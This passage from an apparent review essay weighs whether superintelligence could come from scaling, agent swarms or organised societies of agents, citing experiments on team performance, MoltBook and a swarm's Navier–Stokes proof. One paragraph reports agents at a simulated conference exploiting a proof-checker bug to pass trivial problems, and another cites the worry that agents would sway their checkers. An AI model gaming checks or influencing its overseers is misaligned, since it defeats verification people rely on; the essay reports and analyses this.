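As a remedy, Ding and Wang propose training and running agents in commercial environments that return stable, checkable answers. From figures published by the payments company Stripe, they estimate that its network alone settles between one million and ten million payments a day. The largest curated sets of human preferences used to train language models contain about 100,000 comparisons. But most payment records show only whether the money went through, and Ding and Wang concede that the quality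 of such signals matters as well as their number.

To test their hypothesis directly, they propose training similar models, with equal budgets, on checked commercial data, on simulations and on text the models generate themselves. They say the hypothesis would be weaker if the commercial data did not give the best results. They also suggest corrupting a known share of the responses in an existing agent benchmark to see whether success falls as δ^k predicts. Both tests are still proposals. Alibaba runs trading platforms of the kind they favour, although they say they endorse no specific platform.

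The premise that compute supplies no checks is too strong if applied to every task. A computer can run a program against its tests or check a formal proof, so more compute can produce more verified examples in programming and mathematics. The rules of Go provided the same kind of check for AlphaGo. Ding and Wang accept that simulation has worked in games and parts of robotics, and they limit their claim to tasks whose results people verify through trade, physical outcomes or agreement between several parties. Those tasks make up a lot of the economy, and because a superintelligence has to be better than experts at virtually everything, a ceiling on performance in them would be enough to prevent one.

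### Practice that a data centre cannot provide

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes a common forecast, that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, superintelligence in every other field will follow quickly, perhaps within a year. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed cheerfully warns readers to expect "bombastic claims", but the argument is orderly:

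1. Neither people nor AI models get good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example does not help when there are no examples.
4. Simulation cannot fill the gap. Automated researchers could not tell whether they had succeeded at a task they did not yet understand, and some of the necessary facts, such as what customers will prefer, do not exist until customers choose.
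5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed concludes that an isolated group of AI researchers would raise its scores on benchmarks without a matching gain in the outside world.

Much of the case rests on the difference between doing a task and writing about it. The internet is full of advice on the board game Dominion, so a model can learn to write convincing advice about the game without learning to win it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception because the text is itself the product, which may be one reason AI has progressed faster in programming than elsewhere. Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other tasks are in that position now.

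Reed also points to how companies teach models new skills. Mechanize, which builds training exercises for AI models, says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single observed failure, which suggests that skills don't transfer easily. Benchmarks can hide this problem, as Reed notes that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

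Automated AI research already faces a small version of this difficulty. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of compute improving the harness around the model Kimi K3. The agent inspected failures, changed one thing at a time and retested, and the score rose from 69 to 79 out of 89 tasks. A newer benchmark, HarnessOpt-Bench, tests the improved harness on tasks hidden from the agent. This can reveal that a harness fits only the practice tasks, but not whether the hidden tasks resemble real work, which is Reed's concern.

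The weakest premise is that skill requires practice at the particular task. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise once it covers enough tasks. Reed answers that the case Amodei made to Patel relies on a loose analogy with GPT-2. But newer evidence supports Amodei. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them. Those games give quick feedback and are easy to restart, so they are weaker evidence about negotiating with a government or running a restaurant, where one attempt can take a year.

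Reed considers the objection that AI researchers might invent a system that learns on the job and needs only a little experience once deployed. Reed replies that they could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. This reply is less convincing, because researchers could test a method on new games, new programming languages and obscure branches of mathematics. It is an open question whether success there would carry over to a restaurant.

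Today's laboratories sell their models while they develop the next ones, so they are not isolated. Reed acknowledges that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. Even if a company built factories and had its workers wear cameras to collect data, Reed thinks progress would still move at the pace of the real economy. The argument is therefore about how fast superintelligence could arrive, and Reed says superintelligence is not impossible.

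### What better models would change

Naam's curves describe copies of a fixed model. In his introduction to the essay, Smith says he is unsure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. That improvement may be speeding up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence.

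In an earlier essay on the improvement of models, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that AI's contribution to its own progress would have to be five to ten times stronger for that progress to sustain itself. Smith's answer on this point is much the same. He expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" even without an explosion. The two positions are compatible, since Naam doubts a sudden runaway and Smith describes where ordinary progress leads.

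Better models may also lose less when they work together. *Why one AI is better than four #598* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a decision. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents held the facts that pointed to the right one. Most model families chose correctly in 17–36% of runs, although a single agent with all the evidence nearly always did. One model, Mythos 5, managed about 85%, and Azhar and Warren say the reasons are unknown. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to carefully design how agents are organised, but now thinks AI can simply learn it.

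Some of the losses do not come from the model. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams of language models follow classical laws of distributed computing, and that the structure of the task determines how much a larger team helps. A more capable model might finish each step sooner or find a way to skip it, but it cannot start a step before the results that step depends on exist. So Naam's limit on dependent steps would still apply to better models, but his estimate of how little a swarm adds will probably become outdated.

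Ding and Wang's argument is stronger outside programming and mathematics. A better model can detect an outdated price and try again. It can also write better tests, though it may be better at finding loopholes in weak ones too. But it cannot work out from its training data whether a particular parcel arrived this morning.

Reed's argument would still hold if models improved only through more training of the present kind. Strong evidence of transfer would refute it, for example if a model trained almost entirely on code and mathematics ran a restaurant well at the first attempt. An intermediate possibility is that models come to need fewer real trials. If a model could learn as much from ten restaurants as present models learn from ten thousand, the need for real-world practice would delay superintelligence much less than Reed expects.

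## The view that superintelligence comes from organising many agents and people

Some researchers agree with Naam that a million copies of a model would add little just by working side by side, but expect far more from copies organised into a society. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the usual picture of a singularity, in which one enormous mind keeps improving itself, "almost certainly wrong". Their essay appeared in *Science*, and all three are affiliated with Google. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", as billions of people interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents. They also doubt that "human scale" is a clear standard, because human intelligence is already the product of groups. The definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* partly avoids this problem by comparing an AI with tens of thousands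 of organised experts instead of one person.

### Earlier jumps in intelligence

Evans and colleagues write that primates' intelligence increased with the size of their social groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, so nobody had to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe. Evans and colleagues treat language models as the next step in this series because the models learn from the written record of all this.

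The idea that institutions think is old. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* follows the social scientist Herbert Simon in treating markets and bureaucracies as information processors. It puts AI models in the same class because all three reduce a complicated world to simpler categories that people can act on.

But the history may show only that people had no faster option. Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvements in the design of a mind, in its knowledge and in its division of labour. Human genes change slowly, so nearly all recent human progress came from knowledge and cooperation. Because developers can rewrite an AI system's code in an afternoon, better individual minds could matter much more for AI than they did for people. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the value of cooperation, noting that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity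 if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

### The argument inside a single model

The *Science* essay also cites newer experiments, in which Evans and Agüera y Arcas took part. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models and four ordinary chat models. Another model counted signs of conversation in the chains of thought, such as asking a question and then answering it, or disagreeing with an earlier step. After adjusting for the length of the text, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to question and answer itself than a chat model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to switch perspective. The chat models rarely did either, whether they had 8 billion or 671 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain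 the behaviour. Kim and colleagues call this inner discussion a "society of thought".

They then tested whether the discussion improves the answers. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that goes with words like "Oh!" in conversation. Amplifying it raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

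In another experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and self-questioning and disagreement became more common as it rose. Partway through training, the chains of thought contained two distinguishable voices that referred to themselves as "we". Models that first studied worked solutions written as dialogues also learned faster than models that first studied monologues about the same problems, scoring about 38% compared with 28% after 40 steps of training.

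Evans and colleagues write that this conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The causal tests used small models, mostly on an arithmetic puzzle. The researchers also picked the "Oh!" pattern because it looked promising, and a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped only about 4 points more than a non-conversational one. Amplifying the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its results far more often, so some of the gain may come from checking, which does not need a second voice. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, warn against reading such text as human-like thought. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

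Even at face value, the finding gives some support to people who think scale is enough. Training rewarded correct answers, and the models began arguing with themselves without being told to, much as Sutton and Gwern would have predicted. The reply in the *Science* essay is that current models produce only a single conversation, like the transcript of a town hall meeting, whereas effective groups have hierarchy, specialists and several discussions at once. A century of research on human teams has had little influence on AI reasoning. In the Countdown training, disagreement between the voices increased but reconciliation barely did, which fits the essay's reply.

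### Courtrooms for agents

Evans and colleagues have in mind groups that mix people and AI, which they call centaurs. A centaur may be one person directing many agents, one AI serving many people, or a shifting combination. Agents can also copy themselves. In the payroll example, the agent writing the tax rules could start several copies, have them argue over an unclear rule, and close the group once they had settled it. A copy that met a harder question could start its own group.

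The essay applies this view to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards those they prefer. The essay compares this to a parent correcting a child and says it cannot work for billions of agents. It proposes "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom functions because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills the roles. Agents and people would likewise fill defined roles, some of which would exist to check others. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments of an AI used by the executive.

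Genewein and colleagues describe an incident that shows what can happen without such roles. Researchers set a group of agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several other agents, without being instructed to, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters. The researchers think such powers could have contained the cheating, which is plausible, but they did not rerun the conference to test this.

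Real courts also depend on the independence of their participants, which the proposal takes for granted. A judge and a defence lawyer have different training, different employers and separate reputations. If copies of one model filled every role, a flaw in that model could affect the judge, the lawyers and the jury at once.

### What copies can do that colleagues cannot

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar position from the technical side. They think AGI systems might combine into "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with goals and beliefs that differ from those of their members. An automated corporation would have some advantages over a human one. For example, when an engineer leaves a firm, the firm keeps little of what they knew beyond what is in its files, whereas an exact copy of an AI system keeps its memory.

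Copies can also share what they learn. A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters. If a thousand identical copies work on different jobs, a developer can average the parameter adjustments derived from each copy's experience and apply the result to all of them. The paper cautions that watching someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them. A company could also train one copy as a specialist, run many copies of it when demand is high, and switch off the extra ones later.

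Management might change as well. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can listen to 50,000 employees. An AI chief executive could, "in some quite literal sense", talk to every one of them, which would remove much of the hierarchy. Alternatively, agents might coordinate through auctions and prices, with no one in charge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that people who ask how clever each model will be are overlooking the collective advantages of workers that a company can copy, merge and scale.

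### Committees and corporations

Critics doubt that organising a group can make it brilliant. They argue that a committee of ordinary people cannot match one exceptional mathematician. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted online on each move. Voting is a crude way to organise a group, but no known method would reliably make a group of average players as good as a world champion.

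*Bureaucracy of AIs*, an online essay in favour of organising human-level systems, concedes much of this. It proposes that managers divide a problem, problem solvers work on the parts, collators combine the solutions and inspectors check everything. The essay predicts that such a bureaucracy would solve problems that a large enough team of human scientists would eventually solve, such as building a fusion reactor. It predicts that the bureaucracy would fail on problems that can't be divided into pieces a human could handle, such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

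In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the search towards one where he might combine two ideas. He says Claude suggested an essential step near the end. The proof is a striking success for a human working with an AI, but it is weaker evidence for what large groups of ordinary members can do, since it came from one expert and one of the world's strongest models.

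Corporations are a longer-running test of this view. Kuipers (2012) described them as artificial agents that already share the world with people, yet none has become superintelligent. AISafety.info says they qualify as superintelligent only in a limited sense, and notes that Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

The usual reply is that human organisations lose most of their potential through slow communication and divided interests, and copies may suffer less from both. *Bureaucracy of AIs* assumes that its agents would not seek power, but JustisMills, who helped edit the essay, objects in its text that any agent trying to perform well has a reason to influence the agents that check its work. The essay replies that agents which shut down when a task ends have no reason to flatter a boss or collect underlings, which would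 reduce many of the problems of bureaucracy without solving them all. The simulated conference supports JustisMills's objection, since many of its agents cheated the checker even though they had no careers to advance.

### Shared mistakes

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to the *Science* essay, Petter Holme (2026) objects that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. He gives the falling returns in academic science as an example. He speculates that collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present knowledge, but that collective stupidity now cancels it out. If so, AI systems that learned from that knowledge would run into the same "wall of stupidity".

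Falling returns are weak evidence for such a wall, because they would also appear if the remaining problems were harder. The wall was evidently not close in mathematics, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came eight months after Holme's post. His other warning is more damaging to the *Science* essay, because much of its case consists of analogies with human society. He thinks researchers should stop arguing from such analogies, including his own, because future AI need not resemble human society.

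Copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) holds that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a lone "super-agent" with perfect knowledge. Voting is one way this might work. Suppose 101 agents vote on yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that every agent makes the same mistake on 30% of the questions, and each is right 86% of the time on the rest. Each agent is still right about 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more agents would not help.

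Fast communication can make this worse. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites findings that populations of agents develop collective biases without central control, and that dense communication is associated with settling on scientific ideas too early. A group of copies may therefore do better if some work separately for a while, or if models from other developers are added, though the different models could not share weights.

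### Whether returns have to shrink

Proponents of this view share Naam's doubts about simply adding agents, but they take his curves to describe particular ways of organising them. With a parallel exponent of 0.5, 10,000 agents do the work of 100. If better organisation raised the exponent to 0.7, they would do the work of about 630. Naam allowed for such a breakthrough but doubted that the problems would permit it. Evans and colleagues expect a series of them. Amodei expects these breakthroughs to come from models learning to coordinate in training, while Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

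Even if the exponent rose to 0.7, each new agent would still add less than the one before. Returns would stop shrinking only if the exponent reached 1 or the organisation kept improving as the group grew. The *Science* essay gives no figures for either. Genewein and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, which frees resources for more agents, and a larger group can include narrower specialists. But they add that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, with one general model filling every role under different instructions, and that most of the gains still come from working in parallel.

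## How much more a larger group of agents achieves

How quickly returns shrink is something people can measure. Ord estimated the parallel exponent in *Swarm Scaling*, the post that Clark summarised in October 2026, and he writes it as λ (lambda). Suppose N agents use T tokens each. Together they do as well as one agent that uses

T × N^λ

tokens. In his four-agent example, each agent used about half as many tokens as a single agent with the same performance. The single agent therefore used 2T, and

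4^λ = 2, so λ = 0.5

He estimates more generally that using ten times as many agents has the same effect as using three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 and log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70.

By the same formula, a swarm of N agents reaches a given result N^λ times sooner than one agent but uses N^(1−λ) times as many tokens.

| Agents | Equivalent to one agent thinking this much longer | Total tokens for the same result |
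|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 to 2.6 times | 1.5 to 2.1 times |
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3.3 times |
| 100 | 9 to 25 times | 4 to 11 times |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 times | 16 to 123 times |
| 1,000,000 | 729 to 15,625 times | 64 to 1,372 times |

A million agents do as well as one agent that thinks for roughly 700 to 16,000 times as long. The range is wide because a small difference in λ compounds with each tenfold increase in agents. The bottom rows are also a very long extrapolation, since a million agents is 250,000 times the size of the four-agent swarm.

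Economists call this kind of loss "stepping on toes" and observe something similar when more people join a research effort. In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, says the loss occurs because no single agent in a swarm has all the context.

A single agent has a similar problem on very long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, has a context window of about a million tokens. Beyond that, it has to rely on a summary of its own earlier work, much as a member of a swarm relies on summaries from the others. The single agent's advantage may therefore shrink on such tasks, which would make λ higher there than in short tests.

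The lower λ that Ord had hoped for would have made a large difference. At 0.2, a million agents would be worth only 16 times one agent's thinking, and a data centre full of artificial researchers would hardly matter. At 0.5, they are worth 1,000 times one agent's thinking. That figure is compatible with Naam's reading, which concerns the difficulty of the problems solved. Whether a thousandfold increase in thinking is enough for an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which λ doesn't measure.

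### Teams that share a fixed budget

In Ord's formula, every extra agent has its own supply of tokens. If the agents share a fixed supply instead, the formula predicts that they will do worse than one agent with the whole supply whenever λ is below 1. For example, with a λ of 0.5, four agents that share a million tokens should do only as well as one agent with 500,000.

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT made this kind of comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). (The first author is not the Kim of the "society of thought" experiments.) They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, mostly of three or four agents. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In the second, an orchestrator directed the agents. In the third, all the agents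 debated with each other. In the fourth, the agents had an orchestrator and some direct discussion. Teams and single agents had the same tools and instructions and about the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt.

| Tasks | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
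| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the 81% gain in finance is a rise of 28 percentage points. Across all tasks and kinds of team, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average.

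The finance result doesn't fit Ord's formula, or at least falls outside his range for λ. A team that beats one agent using the same number of tokens has a λ above 1, if more tokens would have helped the single agent at all. In Minecraft, λ was well below 1. So λ varies widely with the task, and an average of 0.5 to 0.7 may describe few tasks well.

Records of the agents' work suggest why. In Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move six blocks into place and craft it. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes only a moment to look up, and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. In finance, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of budget before it got far into either. A team could assign the news, the filings and the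 effects on operations to different agents, who didn't have to wait for one another.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results from their 260 combinations of model, task and team. It predicts that extra agents help less as a single agent's score rises, and that they start to do harm when that score reaches about 45%. On the software and command-line tasks, this rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%).

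This is partly arithmetic, because an agent that scores 60% can't improve by more than two-thirds, while one that scores 35% can improve by 81%. The researchers' own results also include exceptions to the rule. On office work, the single agents scored 62.9% and a debating team still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, the single agents scored well under the threshold, but teams barely helped.

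The exact figure is less certain than the general pattern. All the results come from six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers allowed for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant. They still call the finding their most robust one because the term for the single agent's score remained significant. But that term shows only that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which would be true whether or not teams help. The whole model explains a little over a third of the variation in scores, although it correctly picked the best option, either a single agent or a type of team, in 87% of cases not used to fit it, compared with 20% for random choice.

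If the threshold is roughly right, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, because a single agent will score above 45% on more of them. We can infer much less from the threshold about the tasks people will then attempt. A single agent scores close to zero on an unsolved problem in mathematics, for example, which is below the threshold, so a team might help.

As a team grows, a fixed budget leaves fewer tokens for each turn. In the experiment, the number of turns the agents took, including those spent on messages, rose roughly as the 1.72nd power of the number of agents, so doubling a large team multiplies the turns by 3.3. By this formula, ten agents would take about 157 turns. If they shared 4,800 tokens, they would have about 30 per turn, hardly enough for a sentence or two, while a single agent would have more than 650. In a smaller trial with teams of up to nine, Gemini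 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams hit a hard ceiling at three or four agents, but this applies only to budgets of about the size used in the study. Companies that run large swarms usually give every agent its own budget, often thousands of times larger. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old, and the researchers did not tailor their instructions to each model.

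In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) let the budget grow with the team. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build the same eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which the researchers call the most efficient size. But the total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so if the finished programs were equally good, a single agent built them with the fewest tokens. The experiment did not compare the quality of programs built by teams of different sizes, so it can't show whether the extra agents were worth the extra tokens. A team of eight might still be the right choice when a program is needed quickly.

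### Searches with steps that have to wait

Chai's simulation helps explain why λ would differ so much between tasks. Each simulated task is a search, such as one for a better recipe for training a language model. It has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and each step is a variation on one in the layer above, sometimes combined with others. Chai fitted the shape of these networks of steps to two real searches, one for a way to train a language model and the other for a way to train an image generator. Early steps are quick, and about five in six improve on the step they came from. In the deepest layer, only about one in three does, and a step takes ten times as long as the first. In both real searches, the best recipe was more than 90% of the way down.

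These settings limit how much faster a swarm can finish than a single agent. If the first step takes an hour, a chain of 17 steps from top to bottom, averaging 5.5 hours each, takes about 94 hours. One agent doing every step in the network would need roughly 3,000 hours, so even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 30 times faster. While plenty of steps are ready to start, doubling the number of agents nearly doubles the work done and λ is close to 1, but once agents outnumber the ready steps, adding another achieves nothing. No single value of λ describes both situations, so it is risky to apply a value measured in a small swarm to a million agents.

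A swarm can also find something better, and not only find it sooner. In the simulation, some searches set off in a more promising direction than others. A typical search ends with a best recipe worth about 0.83 on Chai's scale, and about one in six reaches 0.95. If agents run several complete searches separately, the chance that at least one reaches 0.95 is

1 − (5/6)^4 ≈ 52%

with four searches and 84% with ten. More time on a single search would not have the same effect, because an agent that has already tried every step in it has nothing left to find. This is a case where numbers raise the quality of the result, contrary to the usual summary of Naam's argument. The gain would be smaller for copies of one model, since their searches are not really independent.

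### Two million agents and no common task

The largest group of agents that anyone has tested for collective intelligence did far worse than one agent. The group was MoltBook, a social network of more than two million AI agents that post, comment and vote without a person directing each exchange. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed their own agents on the site, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post problems with known answers.

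The hardest questions were 2,158 from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Both are among the models that MoltBook agents most often run on. On MoltBook, only 0.19% of the questions received a comment with the right answer, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on 0.14%.

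The main reason is that 98.4% of the questions got no comments. Of the 35 that did, four had at least one correct comment, and the discussion as a whole was right on three. The two models alone got five and seven of the same 35 right. The sample is too small to show that discussion made the answers worse, but there is no sign that it helped. Most comments offered praise or general remarks, or had nothing to do with the question. When the researchers removed explicit answers and showed the remaining comments to nine models, three improved and five got worse.

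Easier tasks helped to show where the problem lay. The researchers posted 103 primary-school maths questions and spread the necessary facts over several comments, so that an agent had to combine them. One question asked for a basketball player's total score, and gave the number of games in one comment and the points per game in another. Ninety-three of these posts got no reply from ordinary members. The other ten got 17 replies, 12 of which attempted an answer, and 11 of those answers were correct. The agents could combine information from others but rarely tried. Of 50 posts that only asked members to continue a count, 35 got no reply, and just six replies gave the right next number.

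Li and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence does not emerge from scale alone. Their results support this for unorganised crowds, but they aren't evidence about organised swarms. Nobody had asked MoltBook's members to solve problems or rewarded them for it, and most of the two million never took part in the test. The same questions posted on a human social network might get a similar response, which wouldn't show that people can't do science together. For λ, only the agents working on the task count, and on MoltBook there were usually none.

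### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

Unlike MoltBook, OpenAI's swarm of September 2026 had a common problem and people who assigned agents to it. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which engineers use to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had not known whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

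The agents proved that a smooth fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. As the core of the vortex shrinks, it spins faster and faster, but its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the breakdown come from the fluid's own motion, since a breakdown caused by an infinite outside force would not count.

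OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.

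One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. This made Navier–Stokes look promising, so the researchers moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex collect each group's most useful ideas and passed these on. They also replaced the model with a further trained version during the run.

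A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, roughly guesses that people would need 132,800 working hours to translate the 166-page paper into Lean, at 800 hours a page. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

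Work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of 10,000 agents. Each agent sent about three messages an hour and wrote about 48,000 tokens between messages, so nearly all of its effort went into thinking alone. By contrast, the debating teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments sent about two messages for every five turns, on a budget of a few thousand tokens.

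### The dispute over credit

The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The two had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster issued a statement alleging that OpenAI had heard about their method and that its researchers had then used the company's model to finish the work with a single prompt, Scientific American reported.

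Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this at a press briefing, saying that the model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. Scientific American added that OpenAI's proof for the full Navier–Stokes problem did follow a method similar to the one the two mathematicians had been using. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler problem with an outside force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* also raises this possibility.

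The rumour may matter more than the data in judging how much a swarm of agents adds. Knowing that a famous problem has probably just been solved can persuade a company to spend millions of dollars on it after 90 years of failed attempts, even without any details of the method. If a hint about the method also leaked, the agents had fewer approaches to try, and their number explains less of the result.

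### What a run of the same model alone would show

The proof is strong evidence that 10,000 agents can work on one hard problem without getting in each other's way so much that they fail. It does not show how much the 10,000 agents added, because OpenAI reported no run of the same model alone. Any of several other factors might have made the difference: the model was new and more capable than GPT-6 Astra, it improved during the run, and the agents received the Euler result and a selection of each other's best ideas.

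If 10,000 agents are worth between 81 and 625 times one agent's thinking, as Ord's range suggests, then a single agent might have needed roughly ten months to a little over six years to match their 88 hours of work. On that estimate, the swarm did what one agent could have done, but much faster. The estimate extrapolates a very long way from small swarms, though, and Brown told Patel that there is no very good science on scaling at this size. It's also possible that a single agent would never have finished.

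The Euler problem would make a cheaper test. By the same reasoning, the work that 100 agents did in 50 hours should take one agent between 19 and 52 days. OpenAI could run one copy of the September model for two months to see whether it solves the problem. It could also run 100 copies that never exchange messages. If one of those succeeded about as quickly as the original group, the benefit came from making many attempts, and communication added little. If neither the single agent nor the 100 separate copies succeeded, that would be good evidence that a group can solve problems its members can't solve alone. OpenAI would need to repeat each test a few times, because any single run might succeed by luck.

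The Navier–Stokes result is the best of several attempts, and a fair estimate of what large swarms achieve has to include the others. The agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Of those problems, OpenAI reported solving only Euler. Those it did not report solving included the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved two months later. These failures are only weak evidence against swarms, because OpenAI moved agents off the other problems within days.

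## Whether coordination can be engineered or learned

OpenAI's researchers started 10,000 agents and organised them. If the same agents achieve more when they are better organised, somebody has to supply coordination in addition to scale. But if agents learn to coordinate during training, the case for scale gets stronger, because more compute allows more training. Researchers have recently tested both possibilities, mostly on software projects and small puzzles.

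### How a swarm turns one goal into one program

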